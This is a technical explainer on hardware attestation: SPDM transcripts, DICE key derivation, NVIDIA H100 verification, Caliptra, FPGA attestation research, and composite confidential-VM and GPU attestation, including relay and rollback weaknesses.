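The H100's driver and the GPU communicate using SPDM, DMTF's standard for exchanging certificates, measurements and session keys. They first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The driver then reads the GPU's certificates and asks for its measurements, in one request or several.

Signing is slow on a small processor, so a requester can collect many measurements unsigned and ask for a signature only with the last. Under DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), the signature then covers a log of the whole conversation:

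L = negotiation ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ

Each side builds the log from the messages it sent and received. If an attacker on the bus alters a measurement or edits the negotiation to push both sides towards a weaker algorithm, the two logs differ and the signature check fails.

The log restarts whenever the two sides exchange almost any other kind of message. Suppose a requester reads records 1 to 40 without a signature, sends an unrelated request, then reads records 41 to 64 with a signature. The signature covers only the last 24 records, so software that doesn't account for the restart would treat the first 40 as proven even though they are unauthenticated.

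DMTF also defines a record for debug modes, because hashes alone don't show whether an engineer has attached a debugger. The record has one bit each for passive and invasive debugging in progress, and one each for whether either has occurred since the last reset. A fifth bit shows whether invasive debugging has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. A separate set of bits shows which of these states the device can report. A verifier has to read both sets, because a zero in the "ever debugged" bit doesn't rule out past debugging on a device that doesn't track it.

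Deployed devices may use an older version of SPDM than the latest standard. DMTF published version 1.4 in May 2025, but that December NVIDIA (2025) still listed SPDM 1.1 for its network devices, with SHA-384 hashes and 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures.

### A secret that depends on the firmware

If altered firmware could use the attestation key, it could sign a false report that it is unaltered. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) prevents this by deriving the key from the firmware each time the device starts.

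Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes the procedure. After a reset, a small trusted engine reads a Unique Device Secret (UDS) that nothing else on the chip can read. It hashes the first code that will run and combines the hash with the secret in a one-way function, either a plain hash or, with better protection for the secret, HMAC:

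S₁ = HMAC(UDS, H(A))

Here A is the first code and S₁ is the result, which the specification calls the Compound Device Identifier. The engine then locks the UDS until the next reset, erases every trace of it from memory and starts A, handing over S₁. Under Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each later stage repeats the step with the current secret in place of the UDS. If A is a bootloader and B is the main firmware, A computes

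S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(B))

and derives from S₂ the key pair that B will use for attestation.

| What changes | S₁ | S₂ | B's attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | Same |
| The vendor patches B | Same | New | New |
| Malware replaces B | Same | New | New |
| The vendor patches A | New | New | New |
| The operator reinstalls the original A and B | Original | Original | Original |

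Malware that replaces B gets a different secret and cannot derive the old one from it, so it cannot sign as the genuine B. A patch also changes the secret, so after an update the device can no longer prove that it is the same device that ran the old firmware. It also cannot decrypt data that the old firmware stored under its own secret, unless someone arranged to carry the data over.

The verifier can trust the new key through a certificate. A has its own key pair, derived from S₁, and uses it to sign a certificate containing B's new public key and the hash of B. The manufacturer certifies the key at the bottom of the chain. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft released for public review in July, allows the certificates to carry the measurements themselves as extensions. A verifier that follows the chain accepts the updated device once it has a reference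 value for the new B, but one that stored only the old public key will reject it.

DICE also limits the damage when firmware leaks its secret. Suppose a bug in B lets an attacker copy S₂. The attacker can impersonate this device running the flawed B for as long as verifiers accept that version, but cannot compute the secret of the patched version. If the attacker copies S₁, patching B does not help, because the attacker can hash the new B and compute its secret from S₁, so the vendor has to change A. An attacker who copies the UDS can compute all of these secrets, whatever the vendor patches.

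The Trusted Computing Group allows the engine to be either unchangeable or updatable by its manufacturer. In both cases, measurement begins with the code that runs after the engine, so an altered engine would produce the same secrets as a sound one. If the engine is updatable, the security of the scheme depends on whoever controls the update process.

### From the fused key to the H100's report

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each H100's fuses when it makes the chip. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the attestation key, much as DICE does, and signs the attestation certificate with the device identity key. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, which are the lowest two in its five-certificate chain. The driver on the host supplies the other three, and the verifier replaces the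 root with its own copy.

While checking the chain, the verifier queries NVIDIA's certificate status service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Without revocation, the verifier would still accept a GPU's certificate after someone had extracted the GPU's key. The operator might block the query or replay an old response that shows the certificates as valid. To detect a replay, the verifier includes a nonce in this query too and checks that the signed response contains it.

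The verifier requests the report only after this step. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a format, a size and a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and a block of data identifying the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier uses those versions to fetch two Reference Integrity Manifests from NVIDIA's online service, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks against a separate root before it compares any measurements. IETF notes on the service give identifiers such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, in which GH100 is the chip inside the H100 and 535.104.05 is the driver release.

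### One report accepted and one rejected

For example, a company may want to load a confidential model onto a rented H100. The GPU should have driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, the example versions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. That page lists the checks in NVIDIA's verifier, and the table applies the main ones to two cases. The nonces and the record number are invented.

In the right-hand column, an attacker has bypassed a signature check and altered a firmware image that loads after the GPU derives its attestation key.

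| Check | Approved firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates reach NVIDIA's root, and none is revoked | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the report | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce is the one sent | 7c41…, yes | b09e…, yes |
| Signature on the report is valid | Yes | Yes |
| Both reference files found, signed by NVIDIA and for the right versions | Yes | Yes |
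| Measurements match the reference values | All match | Record 23 differs |
| Debugging is off | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Success | Failure |

If attestation succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU's confidential computing mode to its ready state and send the model. If it fails, the customer's software should withhold the model's key. The altered GPU failed because one hash did not match, even though it is real NVIDIA hardware and its report was accurate and prompt.

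The hash doesn't show what caused a mismatch. According to NVIDIA, a legitimate repair to the GPU's memory can also produce one with older drivers, and operators of large fleets have to tell such repairs from attacks.

Suppose the operator flashes an older VBIOS that NVIDIA signed and that has a known vulnerability. The GPU correctly reports the old version, so the verifier fetches the reference file for that version, and the measurements match. The report passes unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that file or revoked its certificate. To protect against rollback, a customer has to add a minimum version to its own policy, which it can do because the verifier's output includes the driver and VBIOS versions. Birkholz and colleagues keep reference values and policy separate for this sort of reason.

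The customer should also decide in advance which other findings should stop the job, such as the warning the verifier produces when NVIDIA has put a certificate on temporary hold.

### What NVIDIA leaves undocumented

An outsider can confirm that an H100's hashes match NVIDIA's list, but can't tell what many of those hashes cover. NVIDIA's reference files label entries with generic names like "Measurement_1", so an investigator who sees a failure at record 23 learns only the record number and two hashes. The label "driver" is also misleading, because the measurements under it do not include the driver that runs on the host, as the forum user with the modified driver discovered.

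Accounts of the GPU's internals conflict as well. According to a talk at NVIDIA's conference, the FSP handles attestation, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a customer worried about the host, but an auditor who wants to examine the code that signs the reports would still need to know which processor runs it.

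Some measurements have no public reference value. For its network cards, NVIDIA publishes reference values only for measurements that affect the device's security. Its *TPM Reference Measurements*, which covers the Trusted Platform Modules in its systems, lists only values that stay the same from one machine to the next. This is sensible because no list could cover every serial number and local setting, but operators have to work out the remaining values themselves, typically by recording them on a machine they believe is clean.

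### Chips from other makers

AMD's best-known attestation reports come from its server processors and describe the processor and a customer's virtual machine. Such a report can confirm the EntrySign fix, but a customer would need separate evidence for an AMD Instinct GPU in the same server. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, produce signed reports on the software image the customer loaded, but not on the firmware of Trainium, Amazon's AI accelerator. Google's servers use its own security chip, Titan, to check start-up firmware, and Google is the main party that acts on the results.

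The bigger difference is in who holds each role. Google and Amazon design accelerators and also run the data centres that rent them out.

| Role | H100 rented from a cloud provider | Accelerator the provider designed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorser | NVIDIA | The provider |
| Reference value provider | NVIDIA | The provider |
| Operator of the machine | The provider | The provider |
| Verifier | The customer or NVIDIA | The provider, or the customer if it can obtain evidence and reference values |
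| Relying party | The customer | The customer |

A dishonest provider would need NVIDIA's help, or a flaw in NVIDIA's chip, to pass off altered firmware on the rented H100. If the provider had made the accelerator itself, it could endorse the altered firmware. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that customers benefit when the vendor and operator are separate, because collusion is less likely. When one company is both, checking the serial number still assures the customer that the promised machine is doing the work. The article finds a software hash alone nearly worthless against a government that compels the provider to install a compromised build.

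The H100 signs its own measurements, people outside Nvidia can obtain the reference values, and customers can run the verifier themselves. A customer comparing accelerators can ask other makers whether the same is true of their chips.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Rival makers could also build the same attestation hardware into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra for this purpose within the Open Compute Project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a block of circuitry, with its own processor and firmware, that a company places inside a larger chip such as a GPU, server processor or network card. The block is intended for every data-centre chip that handles unencrypted user data. The circuit description and firmware are open source, and companies are meant to use them unmodified. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that outside auditors have examined the circuits,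 boot ROM and firmware.

Caliptra derives its keys with DICE. Each certificate has two signatures, one from an elliptic-curve scheme and one from ML-DSA-87, the post-quantum scheme on NSA's list.

| Key | What it depends on | Who signs its certificate | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial device key | The fused device secret | The chip's vendor | Never |
| Local device key | Also random data that the owner adds to fuses | Initial device key | When the owner adds random data |
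| First-firmware key | Also the first firmware, the debug state and the owner's public key | Local device key | When any of these changes |
| Runtime key | Also the runtime firmware | First-firmware key | With any change above, or a runtime update |

Unlocking a chip's debug features therefore changes the first-firmware key, and a verifier that expects a production chip sees a certificate with a different security state. When the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, one of its test goals was to check that, under debug, certificates from one part of the firmware do not lead back to the identity certificate that the vendor signed.

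The table includes the owner's public key because both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, a version of the joint approval described earlier. A remote verifier can confirm that the chip has the right owner's key.

The local device key protects against theft of a chip's fused secret before delivery. Someone who copies that secret at the factory can compute the initial device key and every key beneath it. When the chip arrives, the owner has it burn new random data into one of two 16-byte fuse slots. The thief doesn't know this data, so they cannot derive the new local device key. The owner registers that key and checks all later evidence against it.

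The method is weakest during registration, because the thief still has the initial device key and could use it to vouch for a false local key. The owner therefore has to register the chip over a connection that a distant attacker can't intercept, ideally inside the owner's own building. CHIPS Alliance also warns that the method fails if someone reads the fuses later, for example when a chip goes back to the maker for repair. No general service exists for revoking local keys, so owners have to keep their own list of valid ones. The chip has only two slots, and a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

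The vendor's factory remains a risk. An intruder between the chip and the vendor's signing service could submit their own key and receive a genuine certificate for a fake device. A faulty or malicious programming station could put the same secret into several chips. Under the specification, vendors should analyse these threats and decide how to secure the factory.

Caliptra also depends on the chip around it. In its simpler passive mode, the rest of the chip measures its own firmware and sends the hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If the chip's first code submits a false hash, Caliptra signs it anyway. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table but gives no mitigation. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra authorises the chip's other firmware before it runs, which removes much of the problem. Before its own runtime firmware loads, Caliptra can hold only eight measurements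 sent by the chip. If the chip makes more, it must disable attestation until the next full restart, because a report with missing entries would be misleading.

Attacks that involve taking the lid off the chip's package are outside Caliptra's threat model, as the most elaborate physical attacks are outside NVIDIA's.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the device loaded code the maker knows about, but that code may still have flaws. If NVIDIA ships GSP firmware with an exploitable bug, every GPU running that release will pass attestation until NVIDIA or the customer stops accepting its reference values. The flawed start-up module that Microsoft signed would also have passed this kind of check.

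Few customers can audit this firmware themselves, because NVIDIA distributes most of it only as compiled code. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it refers to something like an audit. One thorough audit of a release can serve every customer who sees that release's hash in a report, so the cost per customer is small. Publishing the binaries, with a transparency log like the one described earlier, would let more people inspect them.

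Attestation improves security only if a person or system acts on the results rather than just logging them. An attacker who obtains the evidence can use the GPUs' exact firmware versions to find which ones have known vulnerabilities. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that a device send sensitive evidence only to verifiers it trusts, which may require the verifier to attest to the device first.

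## How a reconfigurable chip proves what logic it is running

On an H100, fixed circuitry measures the first firmware to run, and every later step of attestation relies on that measurement. An FPGA's configuration engine is also fixed, but on many of the FPGAs that clouds rent out, it can load a bitstream but cannot sign a statement about it. A designer could build a circuit in the fabric that hashes the configuration and signs the result, but anyone who can load a new bitstream can replace that circuit with one that always reports the approved hash.

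In a cloud, the provider's shell loads the customer's logic onto the chip and carries every message to and from it, so a hostile shell could load a different design and answer the customer's challenge itself.

The customer could detect this if the genuine logic held a key that the shell could not obtain. *Salus* (Zou, Li et al., 2024) argues that ordinary FPGAs have no root of trust reserved for the attestation logic. The chips store an AES key, but only the configuration engine can use it, to decrypt bitstreams. Putting a key in the design doesn't work well either, because the developer compiles one bitstream for all customers. Every copy would contain the same key, and the shell could read it from the configuration memory through the ICAP, the FPGA's internal configuration port.

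### Reading the configuration back

Configuration readback, a debugging feature, copies the current contents of the configuration memory out of the chip or into a circuit on it. This helps with attestation because it shows how the chip is configured now, whatever file the operator says it loaded. *SACHa* (Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, 2019) proposes a core in the fabric that attests the entire FPGA, including itself. The FPGA can then check the software on a neighbouring processor without a separate security chip.

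The patent *Configurable hardware device* describes a similar design, in which a static partition receives a bitstream and a nonce, writes the bitstream to the configuration memory, and computes a checksum of the whole memory using the nonce. The memory's total size is known, which limits where an attacker can hide anything.

Suppose the configuration memory holds 1,000 frames, 100 of them for the static partition. The verifier sends a bitstream that fills the other 900, with random data in the unused ones. An attacker who wants to add a 50-frame circuit has to overwrite 50 frames that the checksum covers. To return the correct checksum, the attacker needs a copy of the original 50 frames, and the configuration memory has no room for it.

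An accelerator card has gigabytes of memory outside the FPGA, though, and the host has more. Anyone with the bitstream and the nonce could compute the checksum on a laptop. The verifier therefore needs either a secret that exists only in that chip or control over the device's connections. Such control seems more realistic for a small device in known surroundings than for a rented card in someone else's data centre. The verifier must also exclude registers and memories whose contents change as the design runs.

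### Building on the key already in the chip

Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis (2022), in *ShEF*, start from the AES key that commercial FPGAs can already store. At the factory, the manufacturer installs this key, puts a private signing key in the firmware of the FPGA's security processor, and encrypts that firmware with the AES key. The device then starts as follows:

1. The boot ROM decrypts the security processor's firmware.
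2. The firmware hashes a small program called the Security Kernel, signs the hash with the device's private key, and uses the signature as the seed for an attestation key pair. As with DICE, a different kernel gets a different key.
3. The Security Kernel runs on its own processor from on-chip memory and loads the provider's shell.
4. The accelerator's developer sends a nonce. The kernel replies with a signed report containing the nonce, its own hash and the hash of the encrypted accelerator bitstream.
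5. If the report is correct, the developer sends the key that decrypts the bitstream.
6. The kernel loads the accelerator and then monitors the programming and debug ports.

A circuit called the Shield surrounds the accelerator and encrypts and authenticates everything that passes between the accelerator and the shell. The customer must trust the FPGA's manufacturer and the accelerator's developer, but not the shell, the host's software or the provider's staff.

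Zhao and colleagues measured a start-up time of 5.1 seconds on an Ultra96, a small development board. They were not allowed to install their boot process on Amazon's servers, so they tested the Shield there separately and assumed that the earlier steps had worked. A convolution, a common operation in neural networks, took 1.20 to 1.35 times as long with the Shield. A small complete network took 3.2 times as long, which fell to 2.31 after they replaced the slowest authentication circuit with four faster ones. The Shield used at most 11% of the chip's lookup tables.

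Wang, Chang and colleagues (2023) object in *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* that an insider could put a hostile circuit in the static region and read out the accelerator through a configuration port. Zhao and colleagues intend the Security Kernel to control all access to the fabric, so the disagreement is about whether the kernel can keep the shell away from the ICAP. Every customer's copy of the accelerator contains the same private Shield key, so an attacker who read out one copy could decrypt the data keys of any other customer of that accelerator whose traffic they had recorded.

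### Using a trusted processor to vouch for the FPGA

Salus gives each deployment its own key, created by an enclave, an isolated program that runs inside Intel SGX on the host's processor. The customer must trust SGX, the developer and the FPGA's manufacturer, which keeps a copy of every FPGA's AES key.

1. The customer attests an enclave on the rented server and sends it the hash of the expected bitstream and the location of an empty key slot in the design.
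2. That enclave checks a second one, the secure manager, and passes the information on.
3. The secure manager asks the manufacturer for the AES key of the rented FPGA. The manufacturer attests the secure manager before sending the key.
4. The secure manager checks the bitstream's hash, writes a random key *K* into the slot, encrypts the result with the FPGA's AES key and gives it to the shell.
5. The configuration engine decrypts the bitstream and loads it.
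6. The secure manager sends the new logic a nonce *N* with MAC_K(*N*, ID), where ID is the chip's identity number. The logic checks this against the ID it reads from the chip and returns MAC_K(*N* + 1, ID).
7. The first enclave sends the customer one report that covers both enclaves and the FPGA.

A correct answer in step 6 shows that the logic contains *K*. The researchers treat this as proof of the whole design because a partial bitstream from the maker's tools rewrites every cell in its region, so an attacker using these tools cannot change the accelerator and leave the key in place.

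On an Alveo U200 card, this process added 18.8 seconds to start-up. Editing the bitstream inside the enclave took about 73% of that time, and step 6 took 1.3 milliseconds. The added logic used 8% of the lookup tables in a region covering about a third of the chip.

Zou and colleagues present Salus as suitable for existing cloud FPGAs, but to stop the shell from copying *K*, it needs a version of the ICAP with readback disabled, which these FPGAs don't offer. They suggest that the manufacturer could release one and allow only new versions of its design tools to build shells, but a dishonest provider might keep an old version of the tools. The conflict over inspection is another obstacle, since Zeitouni and colleagues report that cloud providers disallow encrypted bitstreams.

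The FPGA's AES key is also at greater risk than in ordinary use, because it passes through an enclave on the provider's server. If the key is stored in eFuses and the provider breaks SGX once, the provider can decrypt and forge bitstreams for that FPGA for the rest of the chip's life.

*T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the exposed link between processor and FPGA by using chips that contain both. It relies on ARM TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure world and a normal world, where the ordinary operating system runs. Only software in the secure world can reach the accelerator.

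The boot ROM verifies the first bootloader, which then hashes the remaining boot files, including the bitstream. The bootloader creates a temporary key pair and uses the device's private key to sign a report containing the hashes, the serial number and the temporary public key. It then erases the device key from memory and passes the temporary private key to the secure world, where a trusted application uses it to sign challenges from users. Each challenge is a new public key, so the two sides can also set up an encrypted channel.

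On a Xilinx ZCU106 board, attestation added 41.65 milliseconds to a start-up of about 2.1 seconds and had no measurable effect on the accelerator's speed. Users have to trust TrustZone, the manufacturer and the company that installs the device key and signs the bootloader. TrustZone doesn't encrypt external memory, so someone with physical access could chill the memory chips, remove them and read the data. The design doesn't apply directly to a PCIe accelerator card, whose FPGA is separate from the server's processor.

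### A post-quantum protocol with a blockchain

Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks*, designed a protocol for FPGAs in mobile networks. An application provider supplies the bitstream, an infrastructure provider owns the machine with the FPGA, and a third party, typically the network operator, runs the attestation server. The protocol has five phases:

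1. The application provider encrypts its bitstream and sends it to the machine. The infrastructure provider creates a signing key pair and gives the server the public half, the reference values, and an AES key, K_FPGA, that it has already installed in the FPGA.
2. The server sends a nonce N₁. The machine returns N₁ ‖ C₁ ‖ C₂ with a signature, where C₁ and C₂ are hashes of the attestation software and hardware.
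3. The server sends a second nonce, N₂. The machine hashes the encrypted bitstream to get C₃, and a circuit in the FPGA encrypts N₂ ‖ C₃ with K_FPGA. The machine signs the result and returns it.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key that decrypts the bitstream. A post-quantum method called key encapsulation protects it on the way. The machine decrypts the bitstream and programs the FPGA.
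5. The server signs a report of the results, whether they passed or failed, and writes it to a blockchain that only approved members can use.

The best combination used Dilithium (which NIST later standardised as ML-DSA) for signatures and Kyber for key encapsulation. It took about 2% longer than conventional elliptic-curve cryptography. On the larger of the two test boards, phase 3 took most of the time because loading the encryption circuit into the FPGA took about 3.8 seconds. Post-quantum cryptography therefore adds little time here, but it does not help if the wrong party holds the keys.

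The infrastructure provider holds both of the machine's keys. When the server sends N₂, a dishonest provider can take the approved hash C₃, encrypt N₂ ‖ C₃ with its copy of K_FPGA, and sign the result on another computer. The server then releases the bitstream key, and the provider can copy the design or run an altered one. Papalamprou and colleagues argue that phase 2 detects a malicious operator, but the operator can forge that answer in the same way. The protocol protects against an outsider who changes files on the machine without getting the keys.

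One proposal is to generate keys inside the FPGA with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. This would help only if the cloud provider never saw the keys. In *TNIC* (2025), a design for an FPGA-based network card, the manufacturer burns a unique key into each device. The card's firmware then generates a key pair for that device and its controller software, and signs the public key with the burned-in key. The cloud provider handles only encrypted firmware.

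The blockchain makes it hard for anyone to alter an old result without the other members noticing. An append-only log with independent witnesses, like the transparency logs used for firmware, would do the same more simply. Blockchains are most useful when several parties who distrust one another need to agree on the order of their entries, but here the attestation server writes every entry, and any false pass it records stays in the blockchain.

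The ledger also stores the server's conclusions instead of the machine's signed answers, so an auditor cannot repeat the checks. Storing the answers would only partly solve this. An auditor would need K_FPGA to read the answer from phase 3, and anyone with that key could have produced the encrypted text. An ordinary signature from a key that only the device holds would let any auditor check the evidence.

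### When a region changes after the report

Suppose that at 10:00 a customer receives a valid report showing that the FPGA's reconfigurable region contains design A, and starts sending medical images to the FPGA. At 10:05 the operator uses partial reconfiguration to replace A with design B, which gives the same results but copies every image to memory the operator can read. At 10:10 the report's signature is still valid and its hash still matches A, so the customer wrongly believes A is processing the images.

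A new nonce at 10:10 won't reveal the change if the device signs a hash it recorded when it loaded A. The GPU that measures only at boot has the same problem.

| Design | Can the operator replace A with B? | Response to a new challenge at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| SACHa | Yes | A checksum of B, which does not match |
| ShEF | Only by getting past the Security Kernel | The hash of A's bitstream file |
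| Salus | Yes | No valid answer, because B doesn't contain *K* |
| T-Edge | Only through the trusted application, if at all | The hash of A from start-up |
| 2025 protocol | Yes | The hash of A's bitstream file |

ShEF and T-Edge rely on preventing replacement of the reported logic, so their reports stay accurate only while that protection holds. T-Edge either lets only the trusted application reconfigure the FPGA or requires the bitstream to disable reconfiguration until the next restart. If the application legitimately changes the logic, the report doesn't include the change, so the verifier must know from the application's code which designs the application can load.

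Readback catches B only if the verifier checks while B is loaded. Suppose the operator loads B for five minutes in every hour, and the verifier sends one challenge an hour at a random moment. Each challenge has a 5 in 60 chance of catching B, so the chance of catching it within a day is

1 − (55/60)²⁴ ≈ 0.88

By then the operator may have copied two hours of images.

Zou and colleagues exclude replacement during operation from their threat model, but Salus still gives some protection against it. The keys for the customer's channel are inside the region, so replacing the whole region destroys them, and B can't decrypt anything the customer sends afterwards. The protection is weaker against partial changes. The ICAP can rewrite a single frame, so a shell that knew the design's layout might alter a few frames and leave the keys in place.

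A better record would be a running hash that the configuration engine updates at every load:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(bitstream))

If the chip updated a running value with each load, loading design A, then B, then A again would give a different value from loading A once, so the verifier would detect the change even after the operator had restored A. The engine itself would have to update the value, because circuits in the fabric can't be sure of seeing every load. Legitimate changes would also alter the value, so the verifier would need a log of them. Wang and colleagues built a system for chips with an ARM processor that checks each new design before loading it at run time and then reports the newly measured state.

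### What current products report

Some newer FPGAs have fixed hardware for proving what logic they are running. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes Altera chips in which a dedicated security manager controls configuration and gives a remote verifier signed measurements of the configured bitstream. The design software generates the reference values for comparison. This largely solves the problem that a measuring circuit built from reconfigurable logic can itself be replaced, although a cloud customer still needs the provider to pass on the evidence and allow an independent check.

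Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes a controller on AMD's Alveo cards that answers requests for firmware measurements, but the controller's listed capabilities include only unsigned measurements. A compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) could therefore change the values on their way to the verifier. The measurements also cover the card's firmware, not the customer's logic.

The GB200 switch tray is a deployed example of attestation for an FPGA with a fixed job. An external root of trust signs the hash of a board FPGA's bitstream. According to NVIDIA, the bitstream has two flash stores and the root of trust covers both, so a verifier can also detect an outdated or altered copy in the spare one. The signing key stays in the root of trust, where neither the FPGA nor the BMC that collects the reports can access it.

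The hash covers the design stored in flash, which can differ from the one running in the fabric. If an FPGA loads its design at power-up and keeps it, the two should match unless someone changes the flash after the FPGA loads it or reconfigures the running chip through a debug port.

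## Proving the state of a whole server

A signed measurement covers one chip, but a customer's data passes through a whole server. When a customer rents an H100, a program on the server's main processor receives and decrypts the data, and NVIDIA's driver passes it to the GPU. Someone who controls the program or the driver can copy the data before it reaches the GPU, even if the GPU's firmware is flawless. A customer with a valid GPU report still has to confirm that the report came from the GPU that will do the work, that this GPU is attached to a server in a known state, and that the driver is genuine.

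### The virtual machine and its GPU

The customer's programs and the driver run inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing requires such a virtual machine, which has full power to configure the GPU.

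The driver and the GPU first agree on a shared secret through SPDM, then derive their later keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these keys, for different engines, directions and kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so NVIDIA's software encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a buffer visible to the operator. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it. The operator decides which device to connect to the virtual machine, so *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of AI models, has the virtual machine obtain the GPU's attestation before relying on the GPU.

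The processor can also attest the virtual machine. With TDX, it records a hash of the virtual machine's first firmware, then hashes of the later boot stages. A separate program, the quoting enclave, puts these hashes in a signed report called a quote. The quote includes a field that the virtual machine can fill with arbitrary data. Intel certifies a key for each processor, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key.

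### Composite attestation

Composite attestation checks the virtual machine and its GPUs in one procedure. Intel (2026) describes how its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, does this for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs:

1. Client software in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote, plus a report and certificates from each GPU. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.
2. Trust Authority verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
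3. NVIDIA's service checks each GPU's certificate chain and measurements, as for a single GPU, and returns a signed result.
4. Trust Authority verifies NVIDIA's signature and puts that result inside its own signed token, next to the findings about the virtual machine.
5. The relying party applies its policy to the token, which gives an overall GPU result and each GPU's driver and VBIOS versions.

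If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

The token alone does not prove that the GPUs are attached to that virtual machine. A shared nonce shows that all the evidence is fresh, but software in the virtual machine could have fetched a GPU report from another server. The customer can rule this out only indirectly, because the quote shows that the virtual machine runs approved software, and approved software collects evidence from the GPU it is using.

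In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine connects the two reports more explicitly by placing the GPU report in the quote's free data field, so the processor's signature covers both. An operator therefore cannot swap in a different GPU report on the way to the verifier. Altered software inside the virtual machine could still insert a borrowed report, but the quote would then show the wrong software.

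Many clouds manage customers' programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine even if all its software is approved. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a report on the application itself. A key service first checks the virtual machine and GPU, then gives a signing key to a module in the virtual machine's operating system. The module hashes the running application and signs the hash, and the service releases the customer's decryption keys only if the hash matches the customer's policy. The module also disables memory dumps, so that an administrator cannot use one to copy the keys from the application's memory.

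On a server with TDX and an H200 GPU, attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average. Attesting the application added 0.015 seconds, or about 1%, although the standard deviation was ten times that increase. The verifier ran on the same server, so there was no network delay. The timings are a reasonable guide to the delay, but the test was incomplete. The prototype skipped Intel's signature check, because the processor was a pre-production model, and ignored H200 measurements that its verifier did not recognise.

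Confidential computing slows the server much more than attestation does. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% for an 8-billion-parameter language model at the smallest batch size, falling to 35.0% as the batches grew.

### Who checks the driver

NVIDIA's and Google's documentation appear to conflict on whether attestation covers the driver. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes "GPU driver attestation" as confirming that the driver is an official NVIDIA release. According to the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system.

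The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different checks. Google tells customers to enable Secure Boot in the virtual machine, which then loads only drivers signed by the Linux distribution. NVIDIA's attestation covers only the GPU's measurements of its own firmware and fuses.

| Component | What checks it | Where a remote customer can find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | The main processor | The processor's signed report |
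| Bootloader and operating system kernel | Measured boot in the virtual machine | The TDX quote, or a virtual TPM |
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Secure Boot, or a hash in the virtual machine | The virtual machine's boot evidence, not the GPU report |
| GPU firmware supplied with the driver | The GPU | The GPU report |
| VBIOS | The GPU | The GPU report |

A malicious driver that loads genuine GPU firmware could pass NVIDIA's comparison and still copy the customer's data, because the driver holds the session keys. Enabling Secure Boot is therefore essential, but a remote customer also needs evidence showing that it was on and which signing keys it accepts.

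A signed driver can still be old and vulnerable. A customer who wants to know exactly which driver is running can use dm-verity, a Linux feature that a user in the forum thread suggested. It checks every block of a disk against a tree of hashes. The virtual machine can include the root hash in its boot measurements, which ties the driver's exact contents to the processor's report.

Customers also have to consider who signs the boot evidence. On Google's AMD SEV-SNP machines, the hardware-signed report covers the hardware and firmware, while evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages. A TDX quote covers the whole boot chain with hardware-based measurements, so it suits customers who want protection from Google itself.

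### Relay attacks and session keys

As described earlier, an operator can pass off a clean GPU's answer as an altered GPU's. The operator can do the same with whole servers by having the altered server forward the customer's nonce to a genuine server and return that server's report. *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls this a relay attack.

An encrypted connection does not solve the problem by itself. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, shows that the other end holds a particular key, while attestation shows that some machine runs particular software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both checks can pass and still refer to different endpoints.

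The virtual machine can connect the two by generating a key pair and including its public key, *pk*, in the signed report. With a nonce *N*, measurements *M* and attestation key *AK*, the signature is

σ = Sign(AK, M ‖ H(N ‖ pk))

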